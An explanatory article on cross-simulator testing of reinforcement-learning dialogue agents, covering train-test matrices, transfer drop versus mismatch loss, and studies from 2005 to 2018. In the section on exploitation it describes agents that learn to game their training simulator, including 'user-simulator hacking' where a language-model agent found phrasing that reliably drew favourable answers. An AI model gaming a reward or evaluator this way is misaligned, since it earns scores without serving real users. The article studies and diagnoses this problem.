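# Cross-simulator testing of dialogue agents, and policies overfit to one user simulator

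## How agents are trained on simulated users and tested on different ones

A dialogue agent is a program that talks with people to help them do things such as book a flight or find a restaurant. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose what to say or do at each turn. Programmers can write a policy by hand, but since the late 1990s many researchers have instead had the agent learn one by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error over thousands of conversations, with points for the ones that go well. A second program, called a user simulator, usually plays the customer in these conversations.

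A policy's gains on the simulator it was trained with may not carry over to other users, simulated or human. This is called simulator overfitting. Researchers can look for it fairly cheaply with a cross-simulator test, in which they run the finished policy against a simulator that was not used in its training.

### A flight booking as a decision problem

When a flight-booking agent asks a caller where they want to go, the caller might answer "To New York." In the classic modular design, a language-understanding component converts that answer into a dialogue act, such as inform(destination = New York), which records what the utterance does in the conversation. Here "inform" is the intent and "destination" is a slot, a piece of information the agent needs before it can book a flight.

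The agent now has to pick its own dialogue act. It could ask the caller to confirm New York before moving on to the date, or it could combine the two by asking on what date the caller wants to go to New York. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) use this exchange in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* to show the trade-off. The combined question saves a turn, but if the speech recogniser misheard the city, the caller will find the mistake harder to correct.

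Which choice is better depends on how often the recogniser mishears and on how callers react, and neither is known in advance. So researchers write the problem down as a Markov decision process, which has these parts:

- A set of states. With four slots (origin, destination, date, time), each of them unknown, known or confirmed, there are $3^4 = 81$ states.
- A set of actions, here the dialogue acts open to the agent.
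- Transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that the conversation moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The "Markov" assumption is that nothing earlier in the conversation matters once $s$ and $a$ are fixed.
- A reward after each turn. One common scheme gives 20 points for a successful dialogue and takes away 1 point per turn, so a correct booking in six turns earns 14.

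The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at turn $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Papers often report the success rate instead, the share of dialogues in which the user got what they came for, because it is easier to read than points.

The user's behavior is part of the transition probabilities $P$, not a separate item in that list. When the agent asks for a date, the next state depends on whether the user gives the date, gives something else or hangs up. *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Kwan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) follows the field's standard terms in calling the system the agent and the user the environment. The same view applies to agents built on large language models. *Bridging the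 Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts a user simulator as one kind of transition model, a function that takes the conversation so far and the agent's action and returns the user's reply. Replacing one simulator with another changes $P$, so a policy that was optimal with the first may not be optimal with the second.

Q-learning, one of the simplest learning algorithms, makes the dependence concrete. The agent keeps a table with one number $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, its estimate of the total reward that will follow. After each turn it updates the entry it has just used:

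$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big).$$

The update moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ (the learning rate) of the way towards the reward $r$ plus the highest estimate available from the new state $s'$. During training the agent sometimes acts at random to try actions it would otherwise skip. The finished policy takes the action with the highest $Q$ in every state. Both $r$ and $s'$ come from conversations with the simulator, so each entry in the table measures how well an action works with that simulator. Later agents replace the table with a neural network but keep the same training loop.

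### Why people cannot do the training

In *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues estimate that an agent needs about 10,000 dialogues to learn from, while a typical recorded collection has about 1,000. They trained a tourist-information system on 60,000 simulated dialogues, and the average reward levelled off after roughly 25,000. They then tested the policy on 40 people, who held 160 dialogues with it and succeeded in 145. Reaching the point where the reward levelled off with those 40 people instead of a simulator would have taken 625 conversations per person, many of them with an agent that still performed poorly.

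An agent that learns only from recorded dialogues sees only the actions the old system took, so it cannot find out what other actions would have led to. Labels for success and failure help little, because they don't show which action was best at each turn. A simulator responds to whatever the agent tries, as many times as the agent tries it. Researchers still give cost as the reason for using simulators, and *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) starts from the expense of collecting conversations by hand.

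### The kinds of simulator

The oldest statistical simulators are n-gram models, which predict the user's next act from the last few acts in the conversation. Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed the idea in 1997. In the simplest version, the bigram model, the user's reply $a_u$ depends only on the agent's latest act $a_s$, through probabilities $P(a_u \mid a_s)$ estimated from counts in recorded dialogues. This simulated user has no goal and no memory. The 2006 survey gives the example of a caller who is flying from New York and, one turn later, to New York. Levin and colleagues later kept only the probabilities for sensible pairs of acts, such as the chance that a user asked about one slot answers the question or volunteers a different slot. Pietquin then made those probabilities depend on an explicit goal and a record of what the user had already said.

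An agenda-based simulator starts from the user's goal. In Schatzmann and colleagues' example, the user wants a central bar that serves beer and needs its name, address and phone number. The program turns each constraint into an "inform" act and each wanted fact into a "request" act, then stacks them with "bye" at the bottom. At each turn it takes one or more acts off the top. When the agent mishears, offers a wine bar and asks about the price range, the program puts a correction about the beer on top of the stack and the answer about price beneath it, so the user corrects the drink first and answers about price a turn or so later. The probabilities that govern these steps can be set by a programmer or estimated from data. Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, object that the literature often mislabels the whole method "rule-based", and *Statistical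 User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda* treats training on real dialogues as the natural next step. In practice, though, developers usually write the rules by hand.

A learned simulator takes its behaviour from recorded conversations. The n-gram models did this in a small way, but the term now mostly means a neural network that reads the dialogue so far and produces the user's next turn. In a 2016 design by El Asri and colleagues, the network receives the agent's latest act, any slots the agent has got wrong, the constraints the user has stated and the requests that are still open. It returns the user's next intents. Later models also write the user's sentences. Learned simulators save the work of writing rules, but Balog and Zhai point out that they need a lot of data from the right domain, inherit any bias in that data, and will not take a path through the conversation that no recorded user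 took.

In the newest kind of simulator, a developer gives a large language model a description of the user's goal, perhaps with a few sample dialogues, and tells it to play the user. The replies are fluent and varied but hard to control. In experiments that Balog and Zhai review, some simulated users gave up after one misunderstanding, invented a dislike of Chinese food that was not in their goal, repeated the same sentence in a loop, or started acting as the assistant. The last fault may occur because developers train these models mainly to behave as assistants. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) therefore trains models specifically to play the user. By Li and colleagues' count, its training set has 384,000 existing human conversations with the roles reversed.

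### The train-test matrix

User simulators differ about as much as callers do, and the cross-simulator test uses those differences by testing a policy on simulators it wasn't trained on. *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) treats each simulator as a new user with its own communication habits. The test goes back to a 2005 flight-booking experiment, and older papers call it "cross-model evaluation". Before that, researchers normally tested a policy on the same type of simulator that had trained it. A 2006 survey called this practice questionable because it cannot detect a strategy "merely fitted to a particular type of user model".

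Write $J(p,u)$ for the expected score of policy $p$ in conversation with simulator $u$, where the score may be total reward or success rate as long as it stays the same throughout. Write $p_A$ for the policy trained on simulator $A$. With $N$ simulators, researchers train one policy on each and then run every policy against every simulator, a procedure that *A Corpus-free State2Seq User Simulator for Task-oriented Dialogue* (2019) sets out in just this form. The result is a table of $N \times N$ scores, the train-test matrix. Here is an invented one for two simulators, with success rates:

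| Testing simulator | Policy trained on A | Policy trained on B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The policy trained on A succeeds in 90% of dialogues with A and in 60% with B. That looks like a bad case of overfitting, and the number that makes it look so is the transfer drop, the policy's score on its training simulator minus its score on an unseen one:

$$J(p_A, A) - J(p_A, B) = 0.90 - 0.60 = 0.30.$$

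But B is a difficult user. Even the policy that trained on B manages only 65% with it. A fairer comparison keeps the user fixed and changes the policy. The mismatch loss on B is the score of the policy trained on B minus the score of the policy trained elsewhere:

$$J(p_B, B) - J(p_A, B) = 0.65 - 0.60 = 0.05.$$

Adding and subtracting $J(p_B,B)$ shows how the two measures relate:

$$\underbrace{J(p_A,A) - J(p_A,B)}_{\text{transfer drop}} = \underbrace{J(p_A,A) - J(p_B,B)}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} + \underbrace{J(p_B,B) - J(p_A,B)}_{\text{mismatch loss}}.$$

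In the invented table, 0.25 of the 0.30 transfer drop occurs because B is hard for every policy, and the other 0.05 is mismatch loss. If the policy trained on B scored 0.88 on B instead, the transfer drop would still be 0.30, but the mismatch loss would be 0.28. Nearly all of the drop would then come from training on the wrong user. Readers can't distinguish these two cases if a paper reports only the transfer drop.

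The transfer drop can be negative, meaning that a policy does better with a simulator it has never trained on. In the original table, the policy trained on B scores 0.65 on B and 0.80 on A. The mismatch loss on A is still 0.10, because the policy trained on A scores even higher there.

If training worked perfectly, the diagonal entry would be the highest in every row. Perfect training on B would find the policy with the highest $J(p,B)$ among all the policies the agent could represent. Since $p_A$ is one of those policies, $J(p_B,B) \ge J(p_A,B)$. The diagonal entry need not be the highest in its column, because a column compares scores on different users.

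Real matrices do break the pattern. *ConvLab-3* (2022), a toolkit for building and testing dialogue systems, includes two learned simulators called TUS and GenTUS. Against TUS, the policy trained on TUS succeeded in 79% of dialogues and the policy trained on GenTUS in 86%. The mismatch loss is then negative, at −0.07. A better policy for TUS was clearly within reach, since training on GenTUS found one, so the likeliest reading is that training on TUS stopped short of it. Perhaps TUS gave the learner too little variety to explore. Chance is another possibility, and so is a gap between the reward that the agent maximised and the success rate that the table reports. (The GenTUS policy scored only 63% on GenTUS itself, which makes its transfer drop to TUS −0.23. GenTUS is simply the hardest of the toolkit's three simulators for every policy in the table.)

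The mismatch loss is also too small when the policy trained on the test simulator (the diagonal entry) performs poorly, because the loss compares policies trained on other simulators with that one. Comparing them with the best entry in the row instead partly corrects this.

Each cell is also an estimate. With 200 test dialogues per cell, the invented gap between 0.65 and 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.05, as large as the gap. With 1,000 dialogues, it falls to about 0.02. Training is also random, so two runs on the same simulator can produce different policies. To account for this, *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018) trains five policies per simulator from different random starting points, tests on 1,000 dialogues, and reports both the best and the average result.

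Some papers grade each training simulator by averaging its column, on the reasoning that a policy that does well with many different users must have been trained on a good simulator. The grade depends on which simulators are in the set, and the matrix will not show a fault that they all share. For example, an agent that asks for six things at once would score well, on and off the diagonal, if every simulator always answered every question in full, but people would presumably hate it. A mismatch loss also doesn't show which of two simulators is closer to a human caller, which has to be tested with humans.

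### Exploitation and missing coverage

A large mismatch loss can arise in two quite different ways, and the matrix gives the same kind of number for both.

Suppose a programmer writes a simulated caller that says yes whenever the agent asks "Shall I go ahead and book?", even when the date is wrong, and the reward counts any completed booking as a success. An agent trained with this simulator will learn to skip the questions about dates and go straight to "Shall I go ahead?". It will score very well with this simulator, but another simulator that checks the date before agreeing will repeatedly refuse the booking. This is simulator exploitation, in which the policy relies on a response that only its training simulator gives. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes the same problem in an agent trained against a language model and calls it "user-simulator hacking". The suspected trick was a way of phrasing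 questions that reliably drew favourable answers from that one model.

Suppose instead that the simulated caller behaves sensibly but never changes a request. The agent learns to ask good questions and check the answers. Then a different caller confirms New York and, two turns later, says "Actually, make it Boston." The agent hasn't learned to handle the change and books New York anyway. It fails because its training simulator never produced this situation, which is a problem of missing coverage rather than a bad trick learned in training.

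Exploitation and missing coverage affect the Q-table differently. Under exploitation, the entry for "Shall I go ahead?" is high after thousands of updates, but that value is wrong for any other user. Under missing coverage, the entries for a change of destination still hold their arbitrary initial values, because no training dialogue updated them. (A neural network would instead extrapolate from similar states, which may or may not go well.) Reading the failed dialogues will often show which problem occurred. If the agent makes its usual move and the new user responds differently, exploitation is the likely cause. If the new user does something that never occurred in training and the agent goes wrong from there, the cause is more likely missing coverage.

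To fix exploitation, the programmer has to find the odd response and remove it or make it less predictable. Fixing missing coverage requires somebody to notice that a situation is absent and add it, and in current simulators the absent situation can be very ordinary. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) observes that the standard benchmarks for tool-using agents (agents that look things up and make changes in outside software) pair the agent with a simulated user who knows the full task. Even simulators that researchers have deliberately made difficult, with tangents and impatience, give the agent every fact it needs. An agent trained only on users like these would have had no practice with a caller who has lost the booking number.

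## The 2005 flight-booking experiment that introduced the test

By 2005, many research groups had reported that policies trained on a simulator beat hand-written ones when tested on that same simulator. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues pointed out that this amounts to testing a model on its own training data. They trained a flight-booking policy on each of three simulators and tested every policy on every simulator. One policy got excellent results on its own simulator but did very badly on another.

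### Three simulators from one set of recordings

The recordings came from Communicator, a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA. In 697 dialogues, 97 people booked flights, hotels and rental cars with four automated travel agents, built by ATT, BBN, CMU and SRI. The researchers reduced each utterance to a dialogue act, so that "I want to go to London" became provide_info(destination = London). They used the speech recogniser's output for the user's side instead of a corrected transcript, so a simulator fitted to it reproduces the recogniser's mistakes as well as the callers' habits.

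They fitted three of the early statistical simulators described above to these dialogues: Bigram, which bases each reply only on the agent's last turn; Levin, which allows only sensible replies; and Pietquin, which adds a goal and a simple memory to Levin.

Schatzmann, Georgila and Young adapted the three designs for *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems*. The original Bigram and Levin models also predicted the value of each slot (Boston or London, say), but 697 dialogues are far too few to learn this from. All three simulators therefore take their values from the same component, which draws a random goal at the start of each dialogue. Within a dialogue, even the Bigram simulator names the same city each time the agent asks for it.

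The same companion paper is the basis for calling Bigram a "poor" simulator and the other two "good". The researchers fed agent turns from held-out dialogues to each simulator and compared its replies with what the real callers had said. Of the acts Bigram produced, 18% matched an act in the real reply, compared with 38% for Levin and 40% for Pietquin, so "good" is a relative term here. The order of the top two depends on the measure, because Pietquin was less lifelike than Levin in how often and how quickly its simulated users completed a booking.

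### What the agent could learn

The agent had to fill and confirm four slots (origin, destination, date and time), which gives the 81 states described earlier. In each turn it could do one of four things with each slot: ask for it, confirm it implicitly by mentioning the value in passing, confirm it explicitly with a yes-or-no question, or leave it out. That makes $4^4 = 256$ combinations. The researchers dropped the empty turn and added a hang-up action, so the total stayed at 256 and the Q-table had $81 \times 256 = 20{,}736$ entries. They then blocked pointless actions, such as confirming a slot that was still unknown. The agent had to learn when to confirm, whether to do it implicitly or explicitly, and how many slots to handle at once.

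The reward followed the 20-point scheme described earlier, and a dialogue counted as a success only if all four slots were filled and confirmed. Each action was a whole turn, so asking for four slots was penalized no more than asking for one. Q-learning ran for 100,000 cycles on each simulator. Additional runs of a million cycles did not change the policy, so the results are unlikely to be due to stopping training too early.

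For the evaluation, the researchers awarded 25 points for each slot filled and another 25 for each slot confirmed, and subtracted 1 point per action. The maximum score is just under 200. Unlike the training reward, this score includes partial credit for an incomplete booking. They had withheld that credit in training because it would have given the agent clues about how to complete the task.

### A high score that did not carry over

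Over 100 simulated dialogues, the Bigram policy averaged 129.9 with the Bigram user. The Levin and Pietquin policies scored even higher with their own simulators. The best of the four handcrafted systems, BBN's, had averaged 108.2 with human callers. All three learned policies were a success by the standards of the time, but the comparison was loose because they talked to programs, while the handcrafted systems talked to people.

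The Bigram policy's average fell from 129.9 with its own user to 62.9 with the Pietquin user, a transfer drop of 67 points. The Pietquin user wasn't simply more difficult, because the Pietquin policy scored well above 129.9 with it, so the mismatch loss on Pietquin is more than 67 points. The Bigram policy also did much worse with the Levin user than with its own. The Pietquin and Levin policies showed no such loss with the Bigram user, where all three policies scored about the same and the differences were not statistically significant.

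Schatzmann and colleagues also compared the Q-values of each policy's opening move, which were 9.01 for Pietquin, 7.43 for Levin and 4.64 for Bigram. With their reward and a discount of 0.9, a successful dialogue of $n$ turns is worth

$$29 \times 0.9^{\,n-1} - 10,$$

so these values correspond to bookings of about 5, 6 and 7.5 turns. They took the ranking as a sign that better simulators lead to more efficient policies. But each value comes from a different user, and it may only mean that the Pietquin user is easier to book a flight for.

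### Why the Bigram policy stalled

The researchers found the cause by reading the policies. In many states, the Bigram policy's whole turn was an implicit confirmation without a question.

The combined question from the earlier example, "And on what date do you want to go to New York?", shows how an agent could learn this. It contains an implicit confirmation of the city and a request for the date. The Bigram model is built from counts of how often a user act appears in reply to a turn containing a given agent act, so if the caller gives the date, it counts as a reply to both the request and the mention of New York. The companion paper describes a related flaw in the model, which assumes that every agent act triggers exactly one user act, although real callers often don't respond to an implicit confirmation at all.

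Suppose during training the agent tries "You're going to New York" and stops. A person would probably wait for the rest, but the Bigram user replies, the booking moves forward, and the Q-value of that turn goes up.

With the Pietquin user, the same turn goes differently:

1. The agent mentions New York and stops.
2. The simulated user, whose city is correct, usually says nothing.
3. The destination is still known but not confirmed. The policy looks only at the state, and the state has not changed, so the agent mentions New York again.

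If the user replies with probability $p$, this takes $1/p$ turns on average, or ten turns if, hypothetically, $p = 0.1$. The spread of the scores supports this account. The average of 62.9 has a standard error of 14.3 over 100 dialogues, which implies a standard deviation of about 143. If every score were between 0 and 200, the standard deviation could be at most $\sqrt{62.9 \times 137.1} \approx 93$. Some dialogues must therefore have scored below zero, which under this scoring happens only when the agent takes more turns than it has earned points.

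This is simulator exploitation as defined earlier, since the policy depends on a reply that the other two simulators rarely give. The way the agent tracked confirmation may also be partly to blame. In ordinary conversation, a user who stays silent after hearing the correct city is agreeing, but the agent apparently did not count silence as confirmation. If it had, the same policy might have worked with the other two simulators.

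### Four questions at once

All three policies, including the two that did well everywhere, opened the call by asking for all four slots in one turn. Averaged over all states, the learned policies asked for more than 90% of the slots still unknown, while the handcrafted systems asked for between 24% and 43%.

A real caller who hears four questions in a row is more likely to be misrecognised, to misunderstand or to hang up. None of the simulators includes this effect. In the Levin model, the user is just as likely to give the date when the agent also asks for three other things as when it asks only for the date. If the user answered each question with 80% probability, asking all four in one turn would fill 3.2 slots on average for a penalty of 1 point, while asking for one slot at a time would take an average of five turns to fill all four. Asking everything at once is the right policy for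 such a user. The recordings could not have corrected the simulators much, because the handcrafted agents seldom asked for so much in one turn.

All three simulators share this fault, so it does not show up in the train-test matrix. Schatzmann and colleagues noticed it only because they compared the learned policies' behaviour with that of the handcrafted systems. They concede that the high scores are partly due to simulated users who cooperate too readily.

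In their 2006 survey, Schatzmann and colleagues give an example in which the agent asks for origin, destination, date, time, airline and seat in a single turn, and the simulated caller answers all six. They expected such policies to do much worse with people than the evaluation suggested. They had also repeated the cross-simulator test on a larger dataset and found the same pattern, but they used the same three simulators, so the repetition could not have exposed this flaw.

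### A check against recorded dialogues

A trial with human callers was too expensive, so the researchers looked for a test without a simulator. They reasoned that if a learned policy is good, recorded dialogues in which the handcrafted agent happened to behave like that policy should have gone better than the others.

For each recorded dialogue, they looked up every action $a_i$ of the handcrafted agent in the learned policy's Q-table and gave it a score based on its rank:

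$$\theta(a_i) = \frac{1}{1 + \text{number of actions with a higher } Q \text{ in that state}}.$$

An action scores 1 if it was the learned policy's first choice, 1/2 if it was the second, and so on. The average score over all the agent's actions in a dialogue measures how similar that dialogue is to the policy. The researchers then correlated this similarity with the dialogue's evaluation score. Across 643 dialogues, excluding trips with several flights, the correlation was 0.28 for the Pietquin policy, 0.21 for Levin and 0.16 for Bigram. The policies ranked in the same order in the simulated tests. Pietquin also ranked first under two other definitions of similarity.

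These correlations are weak. Even at 0.28, similarity to the policy accounts for only about 8% of the variance in the scores. The researchers called the Bigram result statistically insignificant because it was below 0.195, and they took this as a sign of a poor policy. That cutoff is right for a sample of about 100, but for 643 dialogues it is about 0.08, so all three correlations are significant by the usual test. The results therefore rank the policies, with fairly small gaps between them, but don't divide them into passes and failures.

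A positive correlation also does not prove that the policy's choices made the dialogues succeed. The recordings come from four systems that differed in language understanding as well as policy, and a system with better understanding may have resembled the learned policy for unrelated reasons. In the CMU system's 132 dialogues alone, the correlation for the Pietquin policy was 0.58, so the result depends a good deal on which system the dialogues come from.

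Schatzmann and colleagues accepted that the method gives no absolute measure of quality. They thought it was a good check that a policy is not merely exploiting its simulator's shortcomings, but they seem to have overstated this. The Pietquin policy exploits such a shortcoming by opening with four questions at once, and it got the best result of the three. No handcrafted system behaved like that, so the recordings could not show what happens when an agent does. The check can compare policies on moves that the old systems made, but it is of little use for judging new ones.

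### The claim that transfer runs one way

Schatzmann and colleagues concluded that a policy trained on a good simulator will still do well on a poor one, but not the reverse. They found this promising because developers who built one good simulator would then get policies that work more widely.

The evidence is thin, consisting only of the results with the Bigram user, where the Levin and Pietquin policies did about as well as the Bigram policy. The three simulators are also closely related. Pietquin extends Levin, Levin is a restricted form of Bigram, and all three share one set of recordings and one source of user goals. Policies can transfer easily between such similar simulators. *Dialogue Policy Learning for combinations of Noise and User Simulation* (Lemon and Liu, 2007) mentions an earlier experiment in which Frampton and Lemon trained a policy on a 4-gram simulator and tested it on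 a 5-gram one, and vice versa. The policy worked well both ways, but both simulators came from the same data and represented the same type of user.

The 2005 result also has a simpler explanation. The Bigram user replies to almost anything, so the explicit confirmations that the other two policies had learned work on it too. The Bigram policy fails with the other simulated users because they reply to a narrower range of prompts. If this is right, how restrictive a simulator is affects transfer, and a more restrictive simulator is not necessarily more realistic.

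Lemon and Liu tested transfer between users who differ far more. Their agent had to fill three slots for a database search. The cooperative user replied with probabilities estimated from the Communicator recordings. The uncooperative user picked at random from all possible acts, and was as likely to stay silent as to answer. (They didn't intend it to be realistic, only to mark one end of the range.) They combined each user with low and high speech-recognition noise, which entered through the reward. At low noise, for example, a slot that the agent had filled but not confirmed had an 80% chance of being correct, and a confirmed slot was certain to be. They trained each policy for about 8,000 dialogues and tested it on 1,000 in every condition. The average rewards were:

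| Testing condition | Trained: cooperative, low noise | Trained: cooperative, high noise | Trained: uncooperative, low noise | Trained: uncooperative, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, low noise | 73.66 | 74.72 | 54.86 | 54.48 |
| Cooperative, high noise | 49.64 | 50.08 | 21.07 | 25.36 |
| Uncooperative, low noise | 23.67 | 27.84 | 37.62 | 39.37 |
| Uncooperative, high noise | 9.99 | 14.40 | 8.93 | 10.22 |

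Lemon and Liu concluded that policies trained on uncooperative users do well with cooperative ones, but not vice versa. The transfer drop agrees with them. At low noise, the policy trained on the uncooperative user goes up from 37.62 to 54.86 when the user becomes cooperative, while the policy trained on the cooperative user falls from 73.66 to 23.67 when the user stops cooperating. But every policy in the table does better with a cooperative user at the same noise level. With the testing user held fixed, the result is the other way round:

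- With the cooperative user at low noise, the mismatch loss of the policy trained on the uncooperative user is $73.66 - 54.86 = 18.80$.
- With the uncooperative user at low noise, the mismatch loss of the policy trained on the cooperative user is $37.62 - 23.67 = 13.95$.

At high noise the difference is larger. The policy trained on the uncooperative user loses 24.72 points with the cooperative user, while the policy trained on the cooperative user scores 4.18 points higher than the other policy with the uncooperative user. So the policy trained on the easier user transferred better.

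The evidence for their conclusion about noise is stronger. With either user, the policy trained at high noise did better than the one trained at low noise even when tested at low noise, though only by 1 or 2 points. The policy trained on the cooperative user at high noise was the best in three of the four conditions. A likely reason is that an agent trained with noise learns to confirm what it has heard, which is useful with any user, whereas an agent trained on a user who answers at random learns little about users who don't.

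Also in 2007, Ai, Tetreault and Litman, in *Comparing User Simulation Models For Dialog Strategy Learning*, found a case where training with a less realistic simulator produced a better policy. Their agent was a spoken physics tutor, and its policy chose when to tell students plainly whether an answer was right and when to be vaguer, to keep them feeling certain. They built three simulated students from 130 recorded dialogues. One reproduced the students' behaviour as closely as the data allowed. Another picked any recorded answer at random, whatever the question. The third, called the restricted random model, answered the question it was asked but was equally likely to be right and certain, right and uncertain, wrong and certain, or wrong and uncertain.

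They tested all three policies on the realistic student. The score was the number of dialogues, out of 500, in which the student's certainty exceeded the median under the old tutor, so no improvement would give a score of about 250. In the simplest set-up, the policy trained on the restricted random student scored 390. The policy trained on the realistic student scored 222, even though it was tested on the simulator it was trained on, and the policy trained on the fully random student scored 192. The mismatch loss of the restricted random policy was therefore −168 dialogues (222 − 390). The same policy also scored highest in three other set-ups with different states or rewards. On a second measure, the average share of certain answers, it was clearly ahead in only one of the four set-ups.

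Ai and colleagues attributed the result to sparse data. About a quarter of the possible dialogue states never occurred in the recordings, so the realistic student seldom reached them and the policy had little chance to learn what to do there. The restricted random student visited states more evenly. The fully random student answered 90% of questions wrongly and spent much of its time in long corrections that rarely came up in the test. Randomness probably helped more because the policies learned from dialogues that the simulated students had already held with the old tutor, so much of the variety had to come from the student. In the 2005 experiment, the agent itself tried random actions during training.

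Lemon and Liu's conclusion suggests another explanation for the result. The restricted random student may just have been weak, and policies trained on weak students may also work for better ones. Ai (2009), in *User Simulation for Spoken Dialog System Development*, first repeated the comparison with a more realistic student as the test user. The restricted random policy scored 413, and the policy trained on the test user itself scored 240. To test the explanation, she then lowered a fairly realistic simulator's rate of correct answers from 60% to 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%. The resulting policies scored between 202 and 233. Making the student weaker did not help, which leaves the wider range of situations as the better explanation.

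Ai and colleagues called their result unsurprising because Schatzmann and colleagues had already found that a policy trained on a good simulator can do well on a poor one. But the 2005 study used "good" to mean closer to real callers, and the restricted random student was by design further from real students than the simulator it beat. If "good" only means that a simulator's policies transfer well, the one-way claim is true by definition and doesn't help developers choose a simulator.

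## Policies trained on rule-based users and tested on learned ones, 2018 to 2024

The three simulators in the 2005 experiment were variations on one design. By 2018 researchers could run the same test on two very different designs: agenda-based simulators, which usually follow hand-written rules, and neural networks that learn to imitate recorded users. Policies were then usually trained on agenda-based simulators, so it was important to know whether they would also work with the neural ones.

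Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues trained policies on a rule-based user in *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*. These policies succeeded in 99.5% of dialogues with that user but in only 45.5% with a learned one. Other groups repeated the test up to 2024 and increasingly used it to rank simulators, though it is poorly suited to that.

### Two simulated restaurant customers

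Both simulators play a user who is looking for a restaurant with up to three constraints (food, area and price range) and wants facts about it, such as the phone number. The rule-based one, ABUS, is an agenda-based simulator of the kind described earlier. It passes dialogue acts such as inform(area = north) straight to the agent.

The learned one, NUS, writes sentences. At each turn a small program sums up the situation for it as a string of zeros and ones, which records:

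- the dialogue acts the agent has just used, and the slots they concern
- the requests that are still open
- the slots the agent has got wrong
- the slots on which the user has a constraint

One neural network reads these summaries for all the turns so far, and a second writes the reply word by word. It draws each word at random from learned probabilities, so the same situation can produce different sentences. Kreyssig and colleagues trained NUS on 1,609 dialogues between people and a restaurant information system. If the agent says that nothing matches, the user's goal changes, say from Eritrean food to Spanish. ABUS always states the new goal after such a change, but NUS can leave it out. The researchers redrew any NUS sentence that did so, to keep this difference from affecting the results.

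Five policies were trained on each simulator for 4,000 dialogues each, with the usual 20-point reward and a limit of 25 turns per dialogue. Every policy was then tested on both simulators. The agent works with dialogue acts, so a parser with hand-written text patterns had to translate the sentences from NUS into dialogue acts.

### A 54-point drop

These are the average success rates of the five policies, with their average reward in brackets:

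| Testing simulator | Trained on ABUS | Trained on NUS |
|---|---|---|
| ABUS | 99.5% (13.5) | 94.0% (11.2) |
| NUS | 45.5% (−7.6) | 96.6% (12.4) |

The ABUS policies have a transfer drop of 99.5 − 45.5 = 54.0 points. Almost all of it comes from the mismatch between the training and test simulators. Policies trained on NUS succeed with it 96.6% of the time, so the mismatch loss on NUS is 96.6 − 45.5 = 51.1 points. The remaining 2.9 points come from the difference in difficulty between the simulators. The NUS policies have a transfer drop of only 2.6 points and a mismatch loss on ABUS of only 5.5 points.

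The rewards give a clue to what went wrong. A reward is 20 points for a success minus the number of turns, so the ABUS policies must have averaged $20 \times 0.455 + 7.6 \approx 16.7$ turns with NUS. In the other three cells the average is between 6 and 8. If the successful dialogues with NUS were of ordinary length, about 6.7 turns, and every failed one ran to the limit of 25, the average would be

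$$0.455 \times 6.7 + 0.545 \times 25 \approx 16.7.$$

So the dialogues probably failed because the agent and user repeated themselves until time ran out, not because the agent quickly booked the wrong restaurant.

The five ABUS policies also differed from one another far more when tested with NUS than with ABUS. With ABUS, they averaged 99.5% and the best scored 99.9%, so none can have scored much below 97%. With NUS, the best reached 71.5% and the other four averaged 39%. A developer who tested only on the training simulator would have had no reason to prefer one policy to another.

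### What longer training did

Kreyssig and colleagues also tested policies that had trained for only 1,000 dialogues. The averages were:

| Trained on | Tested on | After 1,000 dialogues | After 4,000 dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUS | NUS | 95.4% | 96.6% |
| NUS | ABUS | 97.3% | 94.0% |
| ABUS | ABUS | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| ABUS | NUS | 42.3% | 45.5% |

With more training, the NUS policies got slightly better with NUS and worse with ABUS. All five declined with ABUS, which would happen one time in 32 if each policy were as likely to improve as to decline. The researchers interpreted this as overfitting and suggested that the policies had learned to exploit shortcomings of NUS. The researchers didn't identify the shortcomings, but the timing of the decline is consistent with their explanation, because a policy first learns behavior that works with any user, such as asking for the area, and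 only later learns tricks that earn an extra point or two with one particular user.

The ABUS-trained policies performed poorly with NUS after 1,000 training dialogues and slightly better after 4,000. This looks more like missing coverage than a learned exploit, because further training with ABUS did little to supply what the policies had lacked from the start. However, an exploit learned within the first 1,000 dialogues would produce the same pattern.

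The first two rows suggest that a second simulator can help a developer decide when to stop training. Scores on NUS were still rising, so a developer would have stopped earlier only by also testing each saved version of the policy (a checkpoint) against ABUS. Machine-learning engineers similarly stop training a model when its error on held-out data begins to rise. The second simulator isn't used for training, only for choosing a checkpoint or choosing among several runs, as with the five ABUS policies above. The final score then has to come from a third simulator or from people, because the developer has chosen the policy that happened to do best on the second.

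### The test with people

The human test partly tested this method of choosing policies. Kreyssig and colleagues took four policies, the one from each training simulator that had done best with NUS and the one that had done best with ABUS. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and asked them to find a restaurant by talking to one of the four, assigned at random. Participants held 250 dialogues with each policy and judged whether they had succeeded.

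| Trained on | Chosen for its score on | Training dialogues | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUS | ABUS (unseen) | 1,000 | 93.4% |
| NUS | NUS | 4,000 | 91.8% |
| ABUS | NUS (unseen) | 4,000 | 90.0% |
| ABUS | ABUS | 4,000 | 88.5% |

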